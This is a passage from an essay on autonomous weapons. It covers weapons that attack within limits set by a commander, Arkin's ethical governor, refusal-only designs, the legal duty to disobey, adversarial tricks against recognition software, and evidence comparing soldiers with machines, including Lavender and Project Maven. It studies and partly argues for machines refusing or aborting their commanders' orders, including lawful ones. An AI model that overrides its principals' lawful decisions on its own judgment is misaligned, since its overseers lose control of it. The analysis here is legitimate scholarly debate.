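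At 2:40 one of the tanks stops at a flooded ford and starts towing out a bus carrying thirty people who fled the village. Nobody is on foot, the tank is one of the three types, and the drone has a clear view and is within its area and time limits. The drone attacks the tank, and the blast kills most of the passengers.

The drone did exactly what the commander had said it would do, but he would almost certainly have called off the attack if he had been watching. The American rule about breaking off would not have saved the passengers, because the drone was able to complete its attack within its limits. The ICRC's limit would not have saved them either, since a tank is military by nature. The attack traces back to a commander who understood the drones and accepted responsibility for them, but the drone did not track the reason he would have had for sparing the bus. Santoni de Sio and van den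 Hoven require only sufficient tracking, so they need not conclude that he had lost control of the whole mission.

His staff can add a rule about towed vehicles the next day, and Devitt's simulations might have revealed the need for one beforehand. The rule would make the next mission safer, but no list of exceptions will cover everything people do in a war. Commanding by limits is most convincing when the target is a submarine in the open ocean, where surprises are much less common, and least convincing in towns, where the commander has the most to foresee.

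Better drones would make the problem harder to avoid. Suppose the drone recognises the bus and can tell it is full, but its orders do not mention buses. If it attacks because the orders permit it, the person who wrote them has in effect decided to kill the passengers without knowing they were there. If it asks the commander, he can decide, provided the radio works and there is time.

The drone could also act on the commander's purpose, as the vehicle did at the fallen tree. It would then have to decide whether stopping one tank is worth thirty lives, and the commander would have delegated the judgement that his limits were meant to reserve for humans. If the drone judged well, this would satisfy someone who thinks the better judge should decide, but not someone who thinks humans command a weapon by setting its limits, because here the limits would not have determined whether it struck.

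The remaining option is to tell the drones to hold fire whenever they detect something that their orders do not cover. They would not have to weigh a tank against a busload of people, but they would have to recognize an unusual situation, which is difficult if nobody has told them what to look for. They would also spare some tanks that the commander could lawfully have destroyed. An enemy who learned of the rule might start towing buses to protect its tanks.

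## The view that a weapon should be able to refuse but not to initiate

A commander could let a weapon refuse his orders without letting it attack anyone on its own initiative. If its software classed the target as a clinic, the weapon would hold fire, but it could not look for another target. Its judgement might save people whom the commander would have killed by mistake, and it could not endanger anyone else by choosing to attack them.

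In the invented example of 1,000 proposed strikes, the commander alone makes 20 wrongful strikes and the machine alone makes 10. If a strike goes ahead only when both would make it, there are 4 wrongful strikes, because each stops most of the other's. But the number of permissible strikes forgone rises from 45 to 85.

Some critics of autonomous weapons would accept at least the ban on initiating force. Asaro, quoted by the security news site The Cipher Brief, holds that even an automated process measurably better than humans should undergo human review before it initiates lethal force. His requirement doesn't rule out a weapon that can refuse, since a refusal doesn't initiate force.

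The effect of this proposal depends on what counts as initiating. If the commander's order has to name the particular target, a person has selected it and the weapon is not autonomous in the strict sense. A ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile could not work this way. If a general order to attack any tank in a strip of farmland is enough, the weapon still selects its targets, and the proposal amounts to commanding by limits with a power of refusal added. But the weapon could then again make the 6 wrongful strikes that only the machine would make. The claim that the machine's judgement can only prevent wrongful strikes is therefore true only if the order has to name the target.

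### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for a weapon that can stop an attack is the ethical governor, which Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built with US Army funding. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe bounds. The ethical governor is software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. It handles each proposal in five steps.

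1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is within the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". Each identification comes with a degree of certainty, and the robot may not attack if this is below a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions. Some come from the law of war, and changing those requires special "two-key" permission. Others come from the rules of engagement for the mission. A single match stops the attack.
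3. It checks whether any rule obliges the robot to attack, such as an instruction to engage enemy convoys. If none does, the robot holds fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least other harm. It then compares that harm with the target's military importance on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 1 it permits no collateral damage, and at level 5 it permits even a high level.
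5. It either lets the attack go ahead or suppresses it. After a suppression it reports which rule was responsible, so that the operator or the planning software can try something else.

The design also lets an operator override a rule through a flag that shows whether the rule is in force. The governor permits lethal force only while somebody has assumed responsibility for it. Arkin's summary of the wider design, quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics*, lists a mechanism for advising operators that they are ultimately responsible for deploying the robot.

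Arkin's team tested a prototype of the governor on a simulated robot aircraft carrying missiles and guided bombs. They programmed the aircraft to attack every enemy it recognised so that the governor would have attacks to stop. In one test, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery inside the permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because a rule forbade strikes close to cultural landmarks.

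In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor found a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. Even its judgement of proportionality depended on a number that a person had entered for the convoy's importance. It allowed the attack because that number was 2, which permits a low level of collateral damage, and would have refused if it had been 1.

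These tests showed that the software could apply its rules to a simulated scene, but not that it could recognise a hospital or a combatant through smoke. The researchers said they were assuming accurate recognition, and they invented the damage figures. The cemetery test also shows that a rule simple enough to encode may forbid more than the law does, because the law may protect the cemetery without automatically protecting soldiers standing in it. Some of the resulting refusals will be mistaken.

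In both tests the governor restrained the aircraft's own software. Someone who thinks a weapon should never initiate an attack would have to replace that software with a human commander and have the governor check the commander's orders.

### A weapon that recognises only protected people and places

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a simpler weapon that does work this way. People choose the target through normal military procedures and send it to the weapon. The weapon then looks only for a short, fixed list of protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. It aborts if it detects one of these that nobody expected. The proposal is meant to prevent cases such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train is crossing, or a missile hitting a Red Cross facility.

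They call this "minimally-just" AI and contrast it with Arkin's governor, which they regard as the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" system. They think software that reasons about proportionality and rules of engagement is prone to error, and they worry that a system that works out when an attack is obligatory may introduce fatal mistakes of its own. A minimally-just weapon never makes that judgment, because it can only decline an attack.

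Suppose a commander misreads a map and orders a strike on a clinic, thinking it is a warehouse. If the clinic has a red cross on its roof, a weapon that can refuse when it detects something the commander did not expect would not drop the bomb. But suppose the planners knew about the cross and had concluded that the building had lost its protection because enemy soldiers were firing from it. The weapon would then carry out the order, because the cross was expected. The commander therefore still decides what to do about any facts he already knew.

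The weapon would not protect an unmarked clinic, or the busload of villagers towed behind the tank unless someone had added towed buses to the list. It also would not assess whether a bridge was worth ten deaths. Signs of surrender are on the list but are much harder to recognise than a painted cross, and Galliott and Scholz accept that some items are harder than others.

Suppose that, in the 1,000 strikes, the minimal weapon would stop only 6 of the 16 wrongful strikes that the more capable machine stops, and would mistakenly refuse only 2 permissible ones. Then 14 wrongful strikes would go ahead and 47 permissible ones would be forgone. The minimal weapon saves fewer people than the more capable machine, but 6 of its 8 refusals are correct, so the commander has good reason to heed them.

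### The soldier's duty to disobey

Under customary international law, every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners, and anyone who obeys one can be guilty of a crime. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), argue that a machine should be able to refuse such an order too. It would have no career concerns or fear of a court martial to deter it from refusing.

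A soldier's duty to refuse orders is narrow, because most soldiers are not lawyers and armies depend on obedience. In Britain, a soldier who disobeys a lawful command can face up to ten years in prison. States also differ on which orders a soldier can refuse. American and British soldiers must refuse unlawful orders, whereas a German soldier may also refuse one that violates human dignity or is of no use for service.

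Grimal and Pollard compare two officers who objected to the Iraq war. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a software project that might have supported the war. The following year, Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy to Iraq because he thought the war was illegal. American courts did not accept that reason, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. If engineers copied each country's rules into its weapons, two allies' drones of the same model could refuse different orders.

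To avoid this, Grimal and Pollard propose a common test. The machine first authenticates the order, then checks distinction, proportionality and precautions, and keeps checking them during the attack. Finally, it compares the order with treaties, the customs of war and military manuals. They think such a system might have stopped the American cruiser USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, because it might have detected the airliner's identification signal.

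They would also have the machine reject lawful orders if it found signs that the commander was acting out of revenge or self-preservation. The duty to disobey doesn't support this. A soldier who refused a lawful order because his captain seemed angry would probably face a court martial.

The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders doesn't fit the clinic case very well either, because an order to destroy what everyone believes is a warehouse is not manifestly unlawful. The rule on precautions gives firmer support for refusal, since it requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Grimal and Pollard argue that the same rule will oblige commanders to have machines check their orders wherever that is feasible. Their argument depends only on whether the check would spare civilians without unacceptable drawbacks, so it applies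 even if the machine is not treated as a kind of soldier.

A machine's refusal may also change the legal duties of the people around it. Walker-Munro's *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* examines the duty of military personnel who act on information from a machine. Australian law protects them for obeying an unlawful order if they did not know it was unlawful and could not reasonably have known. Suppose a drone refuses to attack a building and reports a red cross on it, and the commander then orders a gun crew to destroy the building. If the crew have seen the report, they will find it harder to argue that they could not have known the order was unlawful. But Walker-Munro also warns against relying blindly on a machine and wants personnel to verify what it reports. A refusal gives them a reason to check but does not by itself make the order unlawful.

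The lawyers and engineers who decide which orders a weapon will refuse usually work for the same state as the commander. Grimal and Pollard discuss the Bush administration's attempt to narrow the definition of torture, and argue that a machine should follow the treaty against torture even when a military manual contradicts it. But a government that wanted to use torture would be unlikely to buy a machine programmed that way.

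Thumfart (2023), in *The democratic offset*, likes the idea of built-in restraints against following illegal orders but thinks it matters more whether a society lets its members deliberate and disobey. Soldiers may refuse to fight a war they consider illegitimate, whereas fully autonomous systems would not. A state that replaced its soldiers with weapons that had these restraints might therefore prevent some wrongful strikes but make it easier to wage a wrongful war.

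### Why most refusals can be mistaken

In the invented example, the commander orders 875 strikes. The machine refuses 56 of them, 16 correctly and 40 mistakenly, so most of its refusals are wrong even though it is a better judge than the commander.

The reason is that the commander is usually right. Of his 875 orders, 855 are permissible. The machine refuses 16 of the 20 bad orders, or 80%, and mistakenly refuses fewer than 5% of the good ones. But there are so many more good orders that the mistaken refusals can easily outnumber the correct ones. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, because even a good test may produce more false alarms than true ones if hardly anyone has the disease.

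Most of the machine's refusals would be correct only if it mistakenly refused fewer than 2% of the permissible orders. Under a better commander, a smaller share of its refusals would be correct. If he ordered only 5 impermissible strikes and the machine refused 4 of them, its 40 mistaken refusals would outnumber the correct ones by ten to one. Under a careless commander, the same machine's refusals would be correct much more often. Refusals therefore deserve the most trust under the least careful commanders, who may also be the least inclined to listen to them.

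A commander who investigated every refusal would soon learn that most were false alarms and might stop. That would be a mistake, because a refusal raises the chance that an order is wrongful from about 1 in 44 to 2 in 7.

Commanders could judge a refusal more easily if the weapon reported the reason for it. A commander can check an image of a red cross in seconds, but a bare message that the attack failed a proportionality test gives him little to check. Testers could also publish a separate accuracy record for each kind of refusal, so that false alarms about proportionality would not lead officers to ignore warnings about hospitals.

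### Refusals that cost lives

Commanders attack partly to protect people. If a weapon refuses to destroy a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town, people in the town may die. Refusing can therefore only reduce the harm that the weapon itself does, but it may increase the total harm in the war.

In the example, the refusals prevent 16 wrongful strikes and 40 permissible ones. Suppose each wrongful strike would have killed five civilians. If each forgone permissible strike would have saved one life, the refusals save 80 people and lead to 40 deaths. If each would have saved three, the refusals lead to 120 deaths and do more harm than good. So the case for letting a machine refuse depends on what the forgone strikes would have achieved, and counts of correct and mistaken refusals don't measure that.

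The usual reply is that a refusal is easier to correct than an attack. After a refusal, the commander can look again, wait for the street to clear or send another weapon, but he cannot bring back patients who died in the clinic. Many people also think that killing a civilian is worse than failing to stop the enemy from killing one. They would accept some extra deaths from refusals, though probably not an unlimited number.

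The reply works well for a depot, which will still be there tomorrow, but it is weak when a missile will hit a ship in ten seconds. Grimal and Pollard discuss a fighter pilot whose aircraft checks each of his shots, perhaps because debris could fall on troops below, and they concede that this may slightly increase the danger to him. Militaries could exempt last-second defences or give them a much shorter list of reasons to refuse.

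Grimal and Pollard compare machine refusal with an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error by pushing the nose down. They acknowledge that these systems can fail too, and that a malfunctioning one led to the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX fleet in 2019. They think a faulty checking system would do less damage than a faulty autonomous weapon, because it cannot authorise force. The 737 MAX system was dangerous because it took control of an aircraft that was flying normally, whereas a faulty refusal only leaves a weapon unfired. Their argument holds if not firing is safe, but for the crew of a ship under attack it is dangerous.

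### Enemies who know the rules

An enemy who knows that a weapon will not attack a red cross can paint one on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that the law already forbids this deception and that officers could compare suspicious sites with the Red Cross's records. Once officers had exposed the false cross, it would no longer be unexpected and the weapon would attack, so the deception would only cause a delay.

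Soldiers have the same problem, since they are also supposed to hold fire when they see an ambulance. But some soldiers may notice that the ambulance is full of riflemen, whereas every copy of the same software may fail to detect them.

Some tricks would be invisible to people. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on a stop sign, and software read it as a 45-mph speed limit sign. An enemy might use similar methods to create a red cross that only a machine could detect, or to hide a real one from the machine. Other researchers repeated the test with software that first had to find the sign in the whole scene, and it recognised the stop sign every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that fooling such software from every angle and in every light would be difficult, but they call for more research.

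If someone hid a real cross, the weapon would fail to refuse, and the commander's order would go ahead as it would with an ordinary weapon. A false cross would prevent a lawful strike. Either trick could make a refusal rule useless or turn it into a nuisance, but neither could make the weapon attack someone its commander had not chosen.

Galliott and Scholz want to publish the code and the training images so that researchers everywhere can find and fix the weaknesses. Enemies could study the same material. Publication would give away little about a rule on red crosses, since the rule has been public for over a century. A published list of how many civilian deaths are allowed for each kind of target would be much more useful to an enemy, who could place enough civilians beside each target to prevent an attack.

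### Overrides and predictability

If a commander can override any refusal, he can still make every mistake the machine has caught. If he overrode all 56, the number of wrongful strikes would return to 20. If he cannot override, the software makes the final decision, and he may have to let a correctly identified target escape.

The commander can override refusals without restoring all his mistakes if he learns something new first. Suppose he looks again at each refused order and reaches the right answer three times in four. He accepts 12 of the 16 correct refusals and overrides 30 of the 40 mistaken ones. That leaves 8 wrongful strikes and 55 permissible ones forgone. He gets none of this benefit if he repeats each order without looking again.

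Militaries could also make some overrides harder than others. Arkin's two-key rule for changing the legal prohibitions could apply to overriding them as well, so that a second officer would have to agree. Grimal and Pollard distinguish three strengths of refusal. The machine may warn the commander and let him give a similar order again, reject the order but allow similar ones later, or reject it and block similar orders from then on.

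For nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst, they choose the mildest version, a warning, because they expect strategic decisions to remain with humans. Yet they conclude the same article that a machine "could, would, and should" abort a nuclear launch if any check raises a red flag. A submarine commander who has lost radio contact and holds an apparently valid order could still launch after a warning, but not after an abort.

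Even if a commander cannot override a refusal, he keeps more control over a machine that can only refuse than over one that decides for itself. In the example, the machine that decides for itself departs from his wishes 102 times, including 46 strikes he would not have ordered. The machine that can only refuse departs from them 56 times, and never by attacking. He may also be able to send another weapon if one refuses.

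Some refusals need not surprise the commander. If the weapon's published rule is that it will not fire on a building with an unexpected red cross, he can plan around that rule before the mission, just as he plans around the weapon's range. He has rule predictability because he knows how the weapon will respond to a red cross, even if he doesn't know that it will find one. This works for short lists of prohibitions like Galliott and Scholz's, but much less well for a rule against excessive civilian harm. Even when the commander expects a refusal, he may not want it.

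### Holland Michel's objection

Holland Michel's 2026 essay *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* challenges the assumption that a weapon which prevents violations helps its commander to follow the law. It defines agentic refusal as a system's rejecting or deviating from an instruction to stay aligned with a higher goal, as chatbots already do when someone asks them how to make mustard gas. Holland Michel notes that many people have endorsed refusal in weapons, perhaps without realising it. Amnesty International, for instance, objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that they would be less objectionable if they could.

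Holland Michel argues that stopping a person from breaking the law is not the same as enabling him to comply with it. Compliance connects what someone intends with what the law requires. If the machine blocks every unlawful order, the commander can no longer choose lawful conduct over unlawful conduct, and what he does is neither compliance nor violation but "some third thing". The more directly engineers base the refusals on law, the worse this problem becomes, and the harder it is to meet the standards of human agency that Holland Michel thinks lawful use of these weapons requires.

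The objection has some merit, since a driver whose car cannot exceed the speed limit deserves no credit for staying below it. But few people would remove the limiter so that he could earn credit, and the patients in the clinic have even less reason to care whether the commander deserves credit for sparing them. The objection also applies poorly to honest mistakes, because a commander who meant to hit a warehouse was already trying to comply, and the refusal brings the result closer to what he intended. It applies better when the commander wants to bomb the clinic and only the software prevents him.

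Holland Michel's worry is stronger as a prediction about habits. A commander who expects the weapon to catch his mistakes may take less care over his orders. If he became so careless that he ordered all 1,000 strikes, the machine would refuse 135 of them, including 45 permissible ones, and carry out 10 wrongful ones. The results would be the same if the machine decided for itself, so although a human would still have initiated every attack, his approval would no longer have affected who was killed.

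## Whether machines discriminate better than soldiers

In the invented example, the machine makes half as many wrongful strikes as the commander only by assumption. Anyone who thinks the better judge should decide has to know which judge is better. People who insist on a human decision need to know too, so they can weigh how many lives may be lost as a result. Researchers have collected a great deal of evidence about soldiers' mistakes but much less about machines', and very little of it compares the two on the same cases.

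### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would give soldiers and a machine the same cases, with answers the testers already know. It would count the wrongful strikes each makes and the permissible strikes each misses. Both counts matter because a machine could avoid all wrongful strikes by never firing, or avoid missing any permissible ones by firing at everything.

The choice of cases and test conditions can decide whether the soldier or the program does better. A rested soldier at a desk will do better than one who has been awake for two days, and a program will do better on clear photographs than on ones obscured by dust, showing men trying to hide. Testers would have to make the conditions realistic for both and keep the cases from the manufacturer, who could otherwise train the program on them.

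A weapon's error rate depends on where it is used. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article defending the legality of autonomous weapons, gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that may attack nearby heavy construction vehicles. Such a weapon might make almost no mistakes in an empty desert and many next to a building site.

The soldiers and the machine may also have different information about a case. According to the article, the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream, but a pilot overhead can't, so the law expects less of the pilot. An autonomous drone might likewise lawfully kill a wounded man whom the infantryman would have spared. If testers recorded only legal compliance, the drone and the infantryman would get the same score, so testers should record both what happened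 to the people in each case and whether the attacker could have known better.

### Answers that exist and answers that people dispute

Testers who park a tank, a lorry and a wooden decoy in a field know which is which. They can also hire actors and assign them roles as fighters, farmers or people about to surrender. After a real strike, it is often harder to establish who or what was hit, since the attacker may never reach the site. An army that counts every dead man of fighting age as a combatant will also record very few mistakes, even if many of those men were civilians.

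Part of a proportionality judgment can also be checked against a known answer. If a machine and a staff officer each predict how many civilians a bomb will kill, investigators can compare both predictions with the number actually killed. But there is no agreed answer to how many civilian deaths the destruction of a bridge would justify. Heller doubts that soldiers judge this well, but without such an answer nobody can show that machines judge it better.

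Testers could treat the majority view of a panel of officers and lawyers as correct, but they would then be measuring agreement with the panel. If the panel split seven to four on a case, a machine that sided with the four would lose a mark without clearly being wrong. A machine that judged better than the panel would lose marks whenever it rightly disagreed with the majority.

Consistency is easier to test than correctness, because testers do not need to know the right answer. They could describe the same strike twice, changing only the nationality of the civilians or the order of the facts. A judge who accepts ten deaths in one version and rejects them in the other has made at least one mistake, even if nobody can say which. Passing would not show that the judge was right, because a judge can be consistently callous.

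### The Army's survey in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a survey of 1,320 American soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, which an Army mental health team conducted between August and October 2006. It was the first of the Army's surveys there to ask about ethics, according to Harben's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (2007), the Army's news release. About 10% of respondents said they had mistreated noncombatants, which meant unnecessarily damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or unnecessarily hitting or kicking someone.

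Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, lists more of the team's findings:

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
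| Agreed that they would report a comrade for unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

Well over a third of the troops surveyed thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or get important information about insurgents. Just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission. Troops with high anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low anger, which supports Arkin's claim that a machine without anger would have an advantage.

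The survey is valuable because its respondents were in a war rather than a laboratory. But it counted people rather than decisions, so a soldier who kicked one man in nine months and a soldier who kicked someone every week would both fall into the 10%. The percentages for mistreatment cover property damage, kicks and blows, not shootings, so they can't be used to work out how many of every hundred strikes by soldiers are wrongful. Some troops may also have kept quiet about their own conduct. Much of this mistreatment probably happened during searches and patrols, which a loitering munition can't carry out.

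Arkin also cites evidence that soldiers don't always attack when they are permitted to. S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, claimed that only 15% of 400 men interviewed during the Second World War had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Later historians have doubted that Marshall gathered his figures systematically. Even if the figures are right, they don't show whether the men held fire out of mercy, fear or some other motive.

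### Experiments on soldiers' judgement

Heller relies less on atrocities than on ordinary errors of judgement, and he collects dozens of psychological studies of such errors. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, on firing ranges or with simulators.

Several studies show that people tend to see what they expect to see. Military cadets who had just looked at a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress were more likely to mistake a tool for a gun. Students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands. In another experiment, operators of the Patriot air-defence system classified aircraft on a screen as friendly or hostile. They gave too much weight to whatever they learned first, so the same facts in a different order led them to different decisions.

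Tiredness and fear make judgement worse. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to follow an order to shoot at people nobody could positively identify as combatants. In one study, 49 minutes of demanding mental work made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. In another, anxiety cut the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20% to 40%. Researchers also had police officers decide whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering, and found that making the officers anxious almost doubled their error rate, to nearly 20%.

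The roboticist Noel Sharkey has argued that militaries should respond by training soldiers better. Heller doubts this would help much. He cites a realistic simulation of a ship's air-defence post in which experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. He also cites reviews for the American and Canadian militaries that found no reliable way to remove such biases, particularly when people have to decide quickly.

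Heller's evidence from combat comes mostly from investigations of disasters. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general who investigated it blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model in that place, and the operators discounted signs that they were watching something else. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and killed dozens of people. They had taken its arches as confirmation that it was a Taliban base, although many buildings in the region have such arches.

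The experiments show fairly well that stress and expectation lead to mistakes, but not how often soldiers make those mistakes in war. Researchers often choose ambiguous pictures and short time limits because these provoke errors, so a 20% error rate in a laboratory may be much higher than the rate on an ordinary patrol. It could also be lower than the rate in a street battle, where the soldier is tired, frightened and under fire. No machine took these tests, so they can't show that a machine would have done better.

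Some of the mistakes would also still happen if a machine replaced the soldier. Heller borrows a hypothetical case from the RAND Corporation in which a commander learns that three enemy officials in tan uniforms are driving towards the border in a white Jeep with a black roof. He sends a drone to destroy the Jeep, but the people inside are civilians. He had overlooked that most cars in the area matched the description. An autonomous weapon with perfect sensors would also have destroyed a white Jeep with a black roof, because the commander would still have supplied the faulty description.

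### Tests of recognition software

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* claims that machines can already recognise an enemy uniform and some existing platforms can recognise people laying down their arms and raising their hands. These abilities do not establish how often a machine fails when there is smoke, or when someone surrendering has only one hand free to raise.

In one of the few direct comparisons, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank about 84% of the time. For Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in images, the figure was closer to 60%, and below 30% in snow. The report gave only overall accuracy, without separating false alarms from missed tanks, and the software has had more than two years to improve since. But the soldiers did much better at recognising tanks, which is supposed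 to be the easy part of distinction.

Software can also be wrong without giving any sign of it. In 2021 US Air Force general Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had been trained to find a missile in images taken at an oblique angle. On images of several missiles taken from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90%. A weapon that refers decisions to its commander only when its confidence estimate is low would not have referred most of those mistakes.

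Neither example involves the best software of 2026, which matters most to this question. Militaries tend to keep its performance results secret, and manufacturers have an interest in publishing the good ones, so outsiders know less about it than about other systems.

### Drones in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use drones that can finish an attack by themselves. Typically, a pilot chooses a target on a screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming may have cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

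That is a large improvement in hitting targets, but not in choosing them. If the pilot has mistaken a farmer's lorry for a military one, better guidance makes the farmer more likely to die. The figure does not show how often the software loses the chosen vehicle and follows another.

Heller also compares soldiers and machines on marksmanship. He cites an Army study of 2,000 soldiers in which a quarter hit fewer than six in ten targets in simulated combat. Machines will probably shoot much more accurately, which matters because bullets that miss a gunman may hit the people behind him. But better aim doesn't show that machines are better at telling gunmen from civilians.

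Heller mentions two drones in Ukraine that could apparently operate autonomously, the Ukrainian Punisher and the Russian Lancet, which can circle an area and attack without a human. He says it is unclear whether either has ever worked fully autonomously, since a human normally supervises the mission. If nobody knows whether the machine or the pilot chose a target, a wrongful strike can't be attributed to either.

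### Lavender

The best-known error rate for a military system that identifies people is that of Lavender, an Israeli program that rates how likely people in Gaza are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Officers had to approve each strike, reportedly in very little time, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published an account by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were connected to the groups.

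If the sample was representative, roughly 3,700 of the people on the list were there by mistake. The officers said the people wrongly listed included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't inspect the sample. The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence.

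Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it measures how often Lavender correctly identified people with a connection to an armed group, and not everyone with such a connection is a lawful target. One officer said that the people who trained the program had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. A checker who used the same loose definition would have counted such a worker as a correct result. The figure also leaves out the militants Lavender missed, and nobody published how accurate human analysts would have been on the same names.

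### Two meanings of "without bias"

The discrimination demand requires accuracy without bias, but "without bias" can mean at least two things. Suppose a program finds 90% of combatants and wrongly flags 5% of civilians as combatants wherever it is used.

- In an invented town of 10,000 people, 10% are combatants. The program flags 900 of the 1,000 combatants and 450 of the 9,000 civilians, so 67% of its flags are right.
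- In another town of the same size, 1% are combatants. The program flags 90 of the 100 combatants and 495 of the 9,900 civilians, so only 15% of its flags are right.

The program treats the two towns equally in the sense that a civilian in either one has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged. But its flags are less reliable in the second town. An officer who attacked everyone it flagged would hit one civilian for every two combatants in the first town, and eleven civilians for every two combatants in the second.

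Suppose engineers made the program stricter in the second town, so that it flagged only 50 of the combatants there and 25 of the civilians. Its flags would then be right 67% of the time in both towns, but a civilian in the first town would be about twenty times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second. The people of the first town could fairly call the program biased.

Better software would make both problems smaller, but only perfect software would remove them. If what a program looks for is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect program can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags for the two groups. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved versions of this for programs that score people's risk, such as the risk that a defendant will offend again.

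A military therefore has to say whether reliable flags or equal error rates matter more to it, and the American principles, which promise "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", don't specify this. For a decision to attack, the reliability of the flag seems more important, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one, and a flag that is wrong 85% of the time verifies very little. Equal error rates matter more for judging whether civilians in one region bear more of the risk than those in another. Lavender's 90% is the share of its flags that were correct, so it might have been much lower in a place with fewer militants, even if the program's error rates were the same there.

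Soldiers can be biased in the same two ways, and their biases are harder to correct. Heller describes laboratory experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues in which people had to decide quickly whether to shoot men who held either a gun or a harmless object. Participants told armed men from unarmed ones equally well whatever the men's race, but they needed less certainty before shooting if the man was Black. Engineers can read and change the number that sets how much certainty a program requires, but a soldier may not know that he habitually requires less for some people than for others.

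### Why following the law is harder than it looks

Arkin thinks machines need only follow the law of war more consistently than soldiers do. Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that this is harder than it sounds, because people follow rules so easily that they overlook how much following them involves.

One difficulty is that legal rules differ so much. A computer instruction, such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right", is completely specific, and anyone who understands it knows how to apply it. A moral rule such as "treat people with respect" is general enough to cover countless situations. Most laws fall somewhere in between. Some are prohibitions and some are permissions, and a soldier has to apply many of them together.

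The law is also vaguely worded. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers at sea or in the air to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. How much this requires depends almost entirely on how strictly "reasonable" is read, and on a lenient reading it requires almost nothing. Schieman compares this with telling his son not to hit people. He means something closer to never hitting anyone who isn't physically harming you, and he finds it hard to state all the exceptions.

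Finally, soldiers can rarely apply one law without considering others. The 1907 Hague rules forbid killing an enemy "treacherously", which lawyers have long taken to prohibit assassination, though this is not obvious from the wording. The laws can also conflict. The red cross protects medical vehicles, but American rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Whether to fire on a particular van depends on the law, the local rules and what is happening around it.

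Schieman has some sympathy with the reply that a commander may not care whether a machine follows the law in any deep sense, as long as its actions comply with it. A program could learn from thousands of examples of lawful and unlawful attacks without containing any legal rules. But he points out that such a program would not learn that intentionally targeting civilians is always illegal. At best it would learn a close approximation of that rule, and because engineers can't see how it reaches its answers, they could not be sure when it would depart from the rule. It would do well on cases like its examples but might fail on unfamiliar ones.

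This is a good reason to distrust a program that has only passed tests resembling its training, but a weaker reason to prefer soldiers, whose reasoning nobody can inspect either. Schieman answers that soldiers who break the law can nearly always understand what it requires. That ability matters for blame, and officers can build on it in training, but it did not stop some of the troops in the 2006 survey from mistreating Iraqis, by their own account.

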